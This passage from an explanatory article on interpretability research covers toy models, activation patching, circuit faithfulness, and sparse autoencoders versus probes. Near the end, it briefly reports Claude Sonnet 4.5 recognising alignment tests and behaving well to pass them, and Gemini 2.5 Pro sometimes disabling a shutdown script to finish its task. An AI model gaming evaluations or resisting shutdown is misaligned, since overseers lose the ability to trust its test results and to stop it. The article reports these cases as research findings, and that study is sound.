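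Without ReLU, the pentagon's squared errors in the table add up to 1.5. That is worse than a network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three, which would average 0.6 on inputs like this one. With ReLU and no bias, the pentagon's errors add up to just 0.19. This calculation assumes that one feature is active at a time, which is more often true when features are sparse. If each of the five features is active 10 per cent of the time, about a fifth of the non-blank inputs contain more than one. If each is active half the time, 84 per cent do, and their overlaps add to the error.

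### A thousand runs to get one picture

These networks take very little computing power but are hard to train. Gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights, tends to get stuck in one arrangement when another would give a lower loss, and training is much harder in two dimensions than in three. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained each network several times and kept the best. For one variant with five neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting. A capabilities researcher would know about bad starting weights and local minima, but would rarely have had enough computing power to train a large model 1,000 times.

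The failed runs were also useful. When the team made one of the five features rarer than the others, the pentagon first bent and then, once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, gave way to two opposite pairs that left the rare feature out. By plotting the runs that had got stuck, the team could follow the loss of each shape separately and see that the two curves crossed where the best shape changed. This crossing explained the change, and it would not have been visible in the winning runs alone.

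Comparing runs by score, a central skill in large-scale training, helped less. The team mainly varied sparsity, which changes the task, so a lower loss at one sparsity doesn't mean a better network. They had to look at the directions themselves. Handling data at scale didn't matter either, since the program generates its own inputs. Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the results from an early draft and found it surprisingly easy.

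The idea for the study came from larger networks, where researchers kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. The theory drew on compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, and on an old problem about how electric charges spread out on a sphere. Olah suggested the toy model, and Nelson Elhage ran the first experiments. Two people from large-scale training, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, also helped with the theory. Nanda said on AXRP that they had led OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. Kaplan proposed splitting the loss according to how many features are active, which makes the one-feature case worth calculating. Their contributions were mathematical and didn't require a cluster.

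### Which results hold in large models

One objection to both studies is that their settings are too simple. Modular addition has one exact rule and the network needs only one circuit to compute it, while a language model runs many circuits at once on messy text. In the superposition study, the researchers chose the features and in most experiments made them independent. Nanda himself told The Inside View that people drawn to theory often build elegant accounts of toy models and never check them in a real model, which he considers a crucial mistake.

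Some findings have passed that check. Anthropic's team first found induction heads in two-layer models, and Nanda later found them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. In 2023 Nanda told AXRP that he wanted to know how much of the addition in large language models used some version of the algorithm from his modular addition study, and that finding it there would be strong evidence in favour of toy models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reported that three mid-sized language models, trained on general text and not designed for arithmetic, do add by rotation. They place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, so the representation also tracks a number's size, which ordinary addition needs and modular addition doesn't. This is the best evidence that a toy model can reveal a mechanism that matters elsewhere, although the toy version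 needed changes.

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to real networks, as would the mixture of neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which seemed to them almost "too elegant to be true". The prediction about superposition has held up well. Sparse autoencoders, which are based on the assumption that a model stores its features as overlapping directions, have found usable features in production models, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The method does not depend on features forming pentagons. An early result also suggested that details of the toy model depend on how it is built. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiments with other functions in place of ReLU, the boundaries between storing and dropping a feature looked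 quite different.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a version of the toy model with 1,000 features, some much more common than others, to study why loss falls as networks grow, a question that matters to people who train large models. Weight decay controlled how much superposition formed in networks of several sizes. If the same is true of language models, then weight decay, which engineers choose to reduce loss, also affects how hard the model will be to interpret.

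There is less evidence of grokking outside the laboratory. It also occurs in models other than transformers, but according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers have seen it in only a limited number of classification tasks. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), prolonged training never produced it. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sums levelled off near 98 per cent, while accuracy on held-out kinds stayed at zero. This is consistent with the work of Nanda's team, who also got no grokking with the wrong data or weight decay, but it is evidence against expecting a large model to generalise just because it is trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that such generalisation could help cope with the shortage of good text, citing the toy results as its main evidence. Those results are weak evidence for a claim about language, because most of language doesn't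 follow an exact rule that a model could find.

The explanation of grokking in toy models has become stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which weight decay favours whichever performs the task with smaller weights. This account predicted effects that nobody had yet seen, and experiments then confirmed them. One is "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. The survey also reports that grokking occurs beyond algorithmic tasks and that researchers can cause or prevent it by controlling the size of the starting weights.

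### Judging in advance

Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that he was confused about how far findings from small models hold at larger scale, and that this was partly an empirical question with little data. Nobody seems to have asked capabilities researchers and interpretability researchers to predict the results of the same toy-model experiments, so the case that either group has an advantage is indirect.

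People used to large models know which features of a toy experiment are unusual. Nanda's network was trained 40,000 times on the same few thousand examples, with a weight decay about ten times the usual value for language models. A pretraining engineer would notice both and doubt that a language model would show the same long delay and sudden jump. The engineer would also know that AdamW, the optimiser in that study, is standard for large models, so any quirk it causes deserves more attention. Experience with scaling laws helps too, because it builds the habit of repeating a measurement at several model sizes before trusting it.

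Picking the results that will survive seems to take a different kind of experience, since a loss curve would not have suggested either the superposition forecast or Nanda's hunch about addition. The superposition forecast relied on what its authors had seen inside real networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, later layers have more neurons that respond to several unrelated things than earlier layers do, which the toy model predicts if later layers represent rarer things. Nanda's hunch came from hints of the same waves in a one-layer network he had trained on base-10 sums.

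Researchers also have to check a forecast in a large model, so they need access to one. Nanda could look for induction heads in Chinchilla because he worked at DeepMind, which had never released the model.

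## Testing whether an explanation is true

Researchers with access to a model can also test an explanation by changing the model's activations. The standard method is activation patching, in which they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another and check whether the output changes.

### Patching one attention head

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They often measure the answer by the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". With invented numbers, a test of one attention head goes like this:

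1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3, because the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at the last word with the value saved from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference is now 1.2.
4. Work out how much of the gap the patch has closed.

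recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.6

The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other head. A head that raises the logit difference to −2.3 has a recovery of 0.1. One that lowers it to −3.7 has a recovery of −0.1, so it pushes the model away from the right answer.

A recovery of 0.6 shows that the head's output carries information about how the two prompts differ, and that inserting this output is enough to change the answer. But the head may not have computed that information itself. In the clean run, every earlier layer had already written to the residual stream that the head reads, so a late head can score highly just by passing on what those layers computed.

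A patch can even score well by damaging the model. If it disrupts the model enough that neither name is ahead, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is 3/7, or 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore suggest checking each name's logit separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to one token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

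Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that responds to the two words together. Restoring the head's output in a prompt of random words does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, but corrupting it in the clean prompt breaks the answer. If a model instead has two heads that can each produce the answer alone, corrupting either one has no effect, while restoring either one brings the answer back.

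### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

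The team, most of whom worked at Redwood Research, started at the output and traced the computation backwards, looking at each step for heads that fed the ones they had already found. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this record to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group's attention away from "John".
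- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more groups, previous-token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition in a second way. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly so that the model is less confident when it is wrong. The last group, backup name movers, was unexpected. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backups took over.

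The team then tested the whole circuit. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Removed every head outside the circuit | The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87 per cent |
| Completeness | Removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the two | Small gaps for random sets and whole groups, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
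| Minimality | Looked for a situation in which each head matters | Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value |

The completeness result is the most worrying. A gap of 3.09 is 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so for some sets of heads the circuit poorly predicts what the model will do without them. A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model and so looked more faithful than the final one, but it failed the completeness test much more easily, even on random sets. The final circuit also leaves out the MLPs. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and the team didn't work out what they contribute.

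*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the faithfulness test with other reasonable settings. Wang's team had described connections between heads but tested their description by removing whole heads. Removing connections instead, which matches the original claim more closely, gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Other settings gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and the circuit explains many of them badly, which the average doesn't show.

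The values that researchers substitute for a model's activations help define the task a circuit is tested on. If they use zeros, the circuit has to determine both that a name should come next and which name. If they use averages over similar sentences, these still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which one.

### Many circuits for one task

Automated search tools can produce thousands of circuits for the same task, so researchers can now measure how similar those circuits are. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran such a tool on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. About half produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44 per cent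 mainly in the late ones.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of 10 connections with circuits of 10,000. When circuits were the same size, pairs disagreed about the main layers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. So the tool does find something real, but two competent analysts could still describe the same model in contradictory ways.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for rival explanations. Their program searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them. It found sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that each chose the right name every time. The two sets shared only 96 connections. They concluded that the model has several distinct mechanisms for one task.

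That goes a little beyond the evidence. Deleting the first set leaves 1,193 of the second set's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give, so the two sets don't behave like independent backups. A search over some 32,000 connections may well find a route that the intact model never uses. The experiment does show that finding a small circuit with perfect accuracy is not enough to identify the mechanism.

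Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that gave the full model's answer less often on new prompts. Some disagreement is expected because the score compares whole probability distributions, not just the top answer. But the team could reverse 96 of 100 selected errors by restoring some of the model's original signals, so replacing those signals was at least part of the cause.

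In the same study, Wang's circuit agreed with the full model on 99 per cent of new prompts. It remains a good account of how GPT-2 small reaches its answers, though other accounts would probably pass the same tests.

### Good scores for false explanations

Some explanations pass a patching test even though the model doesn't work that way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one such illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It arises when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component. Their example is a network with three neurons:

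- Neuron 1 copies the input, but has no effect on the output.
- Neuron 2 is always zero, though the output would count it double if it ever became active.
- Neuron 3 copies the input and supplies the output.

An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. A researcher then patches from the second run into the first, but only along the diagonal between neurons 1 and 2. The runs differ by 4 in neuron 1 and by 0 in neuron 2, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, a recovery of 100 per cent, even though neither neuron contributes to the network's normal output. Replacing both neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1), an output of 1 and a recovery of zero.

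The same thing happened on the indirect-object task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in an MLP cut the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8 per cent. A mismatch like this is a reason to doubt the explanation but doesn't disprove it, because a direction that Makelov's team considered genuine also had a larger effect than the component containing it. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

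A more flexible test can more easily confirm a false explanation. Some researchers propose an algorithm, train a map between its variables and the model's activations, and then swap values through that map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex maps give near-perfect matches on the indirect-object task even in language models with random weights. Those models haven't learned the task, so the algorithm must come from the map.

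Random weights are also a useful check on sparse autoencoders. Researchers commonly grade an autoencoder by having a language model describe each feature, then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues graded autoencoders this way for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and for randomised copies of them. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models.

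The descriptions were accurate in a limited sense. A random network still passes on which word it received, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to one particular word, and a language model can describe them accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while those in randomised models did not. The usual score does not reflect this difference. Other measures do better, and in *SAEBench* (2025) autoencoders from a trained model clearly beat those from a random one on most tests that used labelled data.

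Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. When feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points, the autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. However, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a fair amount of room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoder reproduced 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for normal training. The team's test on artificial data is stronger evidence, because they knew the true features. Three of four current designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while reproducing 71 per cent of the variation.

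Researchers can use a similar control for claims about circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's performance, contains everything critical to the task and has no unnecessary parts. The proposed circuit's score counts as evidence only if it stands out from the scores of randomly chosen circuits. *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the correct one.

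### Simple probes and Casper's critique

Interpretability researchers learned some of their most useful lessons from ordinary machine-learning practice. Google DeepMind's team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect kinds of harmful requests that were missing from the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which require far less compute. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

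Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting which headlines had made the front page. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on this study, so the studies aren't fully independent. The team expected sparse autoencoders to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. For scarce and unbalanced data, they used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and then measured the chosen method on separate test data. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve results on average. For mislabelled data, they compared autoencoder probes directly with ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones did better.

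A new method's apparent advantage can depend heavily on the baseline, the simpler method it is compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes. When both used only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 2.2 per cent of the tasks. That figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes could use every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last, but fell to 8.7 per cent when both could use every token.

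The study also corrected an interpretation of one feature that proved too broad when tested on held-out French sentences. The feature had seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, and it separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly. In French it did little better than chance, because it was not active on the French phrase at all.

Results on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) are less settled. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, and a later paper arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform the baselines.

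Stephen Casper had been asking for such comparisons since 2023. In his 12-post series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he argued that if interpretability is meant to help make powerful AI safe, it should by now be producing tools that help with real problems. He also helped build a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans planted in a network, which he discussed on AXRP. Because the designers know what they planted, they can check whether a tool's explanation is correct rather than merely plausible.

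Wang and colleagues had run a small practical test of their explanation. Their circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then chose the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence repeating the original name had no such effect. This is good evidence that the explanation is right, but the researchers admitted that someone could have found the trick without the explanation, and Casper would ask how long that would have taken.

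Defenders of basic science reply that understanding often comes long before its uses. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' close study of a few species, which led to discoveries that mattered well beyond those species. Olah and Jermyn's point that biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count them supports this view. Comparing methods on labelled data also favours probes, since someone has already decided what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that an autoencoder can pick out many separate features where a probe finds only a single broad one. They add that even a perfect list of a model's features might help only slightly with probing.

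This is a good answer to the complaint that the work isn't useful yet, but it doesn't excuse weak evidence that an explanation is true. Claims in basic science also need to be tested with a comparison they could fail, such as one against a random network or a rival circuit. Several of the results above looked convincing only because nobody had made that comparison.

### What an experienced trainer would still have to learn

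Someone who has spent years training models could have designed most of Kantamneni's study. They would expect to choose methods on validation data, tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, use many datasets and test on unfamiliar inputs. They would probably also distrust a highly flexible map that fits everything, since they have seen large networks memorise noise.

Choosing the corrupted input would be new to them. An engineer running a training ablation usually has an obvious reference run, but a patching experiment has no neutral comparison. Each choice of corrupted prompt makes different parts of the model visible. These alternatives to "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" are based on examples from Heimersheim and Nanda:

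| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position | Heads that track either one |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | Heads that track the name itself |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name is repeated | Heads that detect repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | Nearly everything involved in the task |

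A researcher who used only the second of these would miss an important part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more.

Experience with training ablations can mislead researchers about what a component causes. In a training ablation, the engineer changes the design and trains again, so the network can adapt. An interpretability researcher removes a head from a finished network, so later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Backup heads may also take over. If the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent without the name mover heads, an engineer might reasonably decide that the model could do without them, but this wouldn't show that they do nothing in the intact model.

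Training work also gives little practice with rival mechanisms that produce the same output, because two models with the same scores are usually equally good for an engineer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Nodes A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B always gives the right output. Both circuits are as small as possible, and no amount of held-out data will distinguish them. But if A were the whole mechanism, switching it off in the full network would fix the output at 0, and it doesn't, because B still works. Trained networks can have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of small trained networks that found several error-free circuits in a single network. To choose between them, a researcher has to think of the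 rival explanation first, then find an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results.

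## Training habits that help and habits that mislead

Nanda tells newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basic techniques, including activation patching, before starting their own research. Instincts take longer to change, and he warns that people with research experience in another field should expect to relearn some of theirs. For someone who has trained large models, the most suspect instinct is to trust a score.

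### Measuring the wrong thing carefully

Olah and Jermyn argue in their 2024 essay that most researchers train in mature disciplines, where earlier generations worked out what to measure and what the measurements mean. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is a sensible concept. One of them can define a number, call it interpretability and measure it very rigorously, with error bars, even though it has little to do with interpretability. Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of cargo-cult science. Measuring the number more carefully doesn't make it a better measure of interpretability.

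A single number also leaves out a lot of information. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. On a plot, one is a loose line, one is a smooth curve, and a single stray point distorts each of the other two.

Scores work best when researchers already know the possible answers. A physicist testing general relativity against one named rival can look for a quantity that the two theories predict differently. But a physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations of the Sun's heat would have missed the right one, because nobody yet knew about nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at a similarly early stage, so its researchers need observations rich enough to suggest new hypotheses.

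Researchers studying a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello wanted to know whether its activations recorded which squares held black pieces and which held white. Linear probes failed, so they trained nonlinear ones, which scored well. Anyone used to raising a score might have done the same. Nanda told The Inside View that he later found a simpler explanation: the network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move. A piece marked "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so no single direction can mean "black" throughout the game. The nonlinear probes had succeeded despite using the wrong labels, and linear probes worked once the labels were "mine" and "theirs".

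### The tanh penalty

Olah and Jermyn's own example comes from training sparse autoencoders. The training program minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty for active features. The usual penalty, called L1, grows in proportion to each feature's strength, so it also makes active features weaker than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describes an attempt to prevent this with a different penalty:

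penalty = (A/B) × tanh(Bf)

Here f is a feature's strength, and A and B are settings. The tanh function rises steadily near zero and then levels off, so the penalty pushes weak features towards zero as L1 does but hardly affects strong ones. For a single feature with true strength s, training looks for the f that minimises (s − f)² plus the penalty. With A and B both set to 1, and an L1 penalty of the same initial steepness, the results are:

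| True strength | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength with L1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Strength with tanh | 0 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

The team judged its autoencoders by how many features were active at once and how much of the language model's performance remained when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. The tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers inspected the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, some more than 10 per cent of the time.

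The average number of active features can easily hide features that are active too often. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,000 features, each active on 1 per cent of inputs, so that an average of 10 are active on each input. Another has 50 features active on 10 per cent of inputs and 950 active on 0.5 per cent. Its average of 9.75 looks slightly better, but its 50 most active features are probably too common to mean anything specific.

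The team tried a wide range of values for A and B, couldn't fix the problem, and put the idea aside. The essay's account ends there, but Anthropic later returned to the tanh penalty. In April 2024 it described a new training setup that came from work "explicitly focused on lowering loss", though it acknowledged that loss wasn't the ultimate goal. By August, Anthropic no longer saw the problem with tanh, which produced about as many very common features as other designs did, and these were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the new setup had helped, though it hadn't run the ablations to check. A tanh penalty then appeared in the training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which Jermyn co-wrote.

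So inspection revealed a failure that the scores didn't show, and work aimed at lowering a score probably fixed it. The example still warns against relying on scores alone, but it gives little reason to avoid optimising them.

### When looking is enough

Without a trusted score, researchers need another way to tell a real finding from an imagined one. Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex and detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody understands it yet. Robert Hooke didn't need error bars when he drew the cells he saw under his microscope in the 17th century, because a faulty lens could have distorted the image but not created its walls and chambers. His finding would have stood even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

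People who train large models already know scaling laws. Olah and Jermyn count these as one such signal, because they think lines this clean on logarithmic axes must reveal something about neural networks.

Researchers first have to rule out other sources of the pattern. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected a network's output. They often show crisp outlines, but these may come from the photograph rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which the maps still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

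The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. In a similar example from the paper, a probe partly separated positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends checking results against random networks and using more statistics, including uncertainty estimates.

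*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) raises the related concern that many interpretability findings rest on small, possibly cherry-picked sets of examples. It suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, as R² does for a regression. It also says researchers don't agree on how to judge whether an explanation is complete, which is close to Olah and Jermyn's starting point.

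Much of this disagreement is about different stages of research. In *My Research Process*, Nanda says that studying a single prompt in depth is fine while exploring. To test a hypothesis, he wants quantitative evidence, or randomly chosen case studies if case studies are unavoidable. He makes an exception for claims that at least one example of something exists, such as Hooke's. "This feature detects living rooms" is a claim about every input, so a few striking examples can't establish it.

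### Making a number go up

Nanda has criticised machine-learning culture more directly. In 2023 he told The Inside View that the drive to "make number go up" and set benchmark records was fundamentally the wrong mindset for interpretability, and that he considered his lack of a machine-learning background an advantage. He said people often lose interest in the field when they ask whether an algorithm found in one model exists in others and learn that nobody knows. He thinks a researcher should be willing to study one model in great depth, because there is a fact about what that model has learned.

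He has since moved some way towards measurement. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that if a technique let one team find a model's hidden goal faster than teams without it, he would believe it had some value, even if the researchers had missed some nuance. His team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team regrets judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, because it was unclear what any particular error meant.

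Olah and Jermyn would presumably agree, but the DeepMind team's solution is a better metric, based on a task closely tied to the real goal. The team acknowledges that this can fail too, since a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and miss strategic deception. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful for checking a final result but not especially helpful while he is looking for one. These researchers all distrust unvalidated scores, but they disagree about how early in a project a good score helps.

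### A plot every few minutes

Nanda recommends making a new plot at least every few minutes if the experiments allow it. After two hours without learning anything, he would try another approach, and after two or three dead ends he might choose another problem. A single ablation for SmolLM3 took about a day and a half, long enough to make 144 plots at a rate of one every five minutes, eight hours a day.

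When each experiment takes days of computing, it makes sense to plan carefully and choose the measurements in advance. With a small model in a notebook, the same caution wastes time, because a researcher could run dozens of rough experiments in the afternoon she spends designing a perfect one. People from other fields can be overcautious too. Nanda writes that, as a former pure mathematician, he struggled to act without knowing the right next step.

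However, fast exploration makes false discoveries more likely. If a researcher makes 100 comparisons where there is nothing to find, and accepts any result that would occur by chance at most one time in 20, she should expect five false discoveries. An engineer who is used to deciding beforehand what would count as success has some protection against this.

The two ways of working also overlap. When an interpretability project does involve training, Nanda advises testing the code on the smallest possible model and starting with a little data, much as pretraining teams do before a large run.

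### Taste and technique

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah divides research ability into taste (choosing good problems and good ways to attack them) and technique (carrying out the work). Technique includes handling pipettes in chemistry, and training models, programming and managing distributed systems in machine learning.

Olah thinks people learn technique best by working closely with someone who has it, especially through pair programming. Taste develops more slowly because a researcher may have to finish a whole project to find out whether the idea was good. As a shortcut, he suggests listing possible problems and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten.

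Olah and Jermyn's warning is mainly about taste, so people with training experience could still have a large advantage in technique. Anthropic's February 2024 update gives an example of the technical problems involved. The team was using "ghost grads", a method for reviving autoencoder features that had stopped activating, and a bug applied it to every feature at the start of training. Removing the bug made the loss worse, so nobody could have found it by looking for a bad loss. Ghost grads had also helped a lot with one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. An experienced trainer would have seen other promising tricks fail at scale and would know to test this one on larger models.

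People who train large models also tend to distrust results that look too good. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Perfect benchmark scores are often a sign that the questions leaked into the training data, so a pretraining engineer might well have doubted the zero, but finding and removing the direction took interpretability skills.

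Ordinary debugging is sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are too fond of elaborate methods, so an engineer's preference for quick fixes could help correct this.

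### What would count as evidence

Most of the evidence that training habits hurt interpretability research is testimony from senior researchers, and little of it is specific to people who train models. Olah and Jermyn's warning applies to anyone from a mature discipline, including physicists. Model trainers may be better prepared than some, because they already know that a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. But when training models, they usually have other tests to use, which an interpretability researcher may not have.

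A fair experiment would give the same short interpretability course to former model trainers, physicists with similar research experience, and beginners. Everyone would then study a mix of networks with planted mechanisms and random networks with none. They would also see a score that sometimes improved as the explanation got worse, as happened with tanh. If training habits do harm, the former trainers should follow the misleading score more often than the other groups. If their technique transfers, they should get experiments working sooner. Both could happen. If the physicists were misled as often as the former trainers, the problem would come from working in any mature discipline, not from model training in particular.

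Such a study would need about 80 people per group to reliably tell a 60 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one, although giving each person several networks would reduce that number. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

Evidence from mentoring programmes could be easier to collect. Many applicants to Nanda's stream of MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, are new to the field and spend a weekend on a small interpretability project. Judges could rate these projects without seeing the applicants' backgrounds, then check whether experience of training large models predicted better work or particular mistakes. The applicants would be self-selected, and the ratings would depend on the judges' taste.

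## Sparse autoencoders and activation pipelines as training work

The transfer of technique is easier to trace than the effect of training habits, because some of the main interpretability tools are large trained networks. Building a sparse autoencoder involves setting up a data pipeline, running jobs on a cluster, choosing a sensible learning rate and monitoring the loss, most of which a pretraining engineer already knows how to do.

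### Equations and a small example

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, and passes it through two layers. The encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + sum over i of fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and bias for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and c is one more bias. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

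loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum over i of fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

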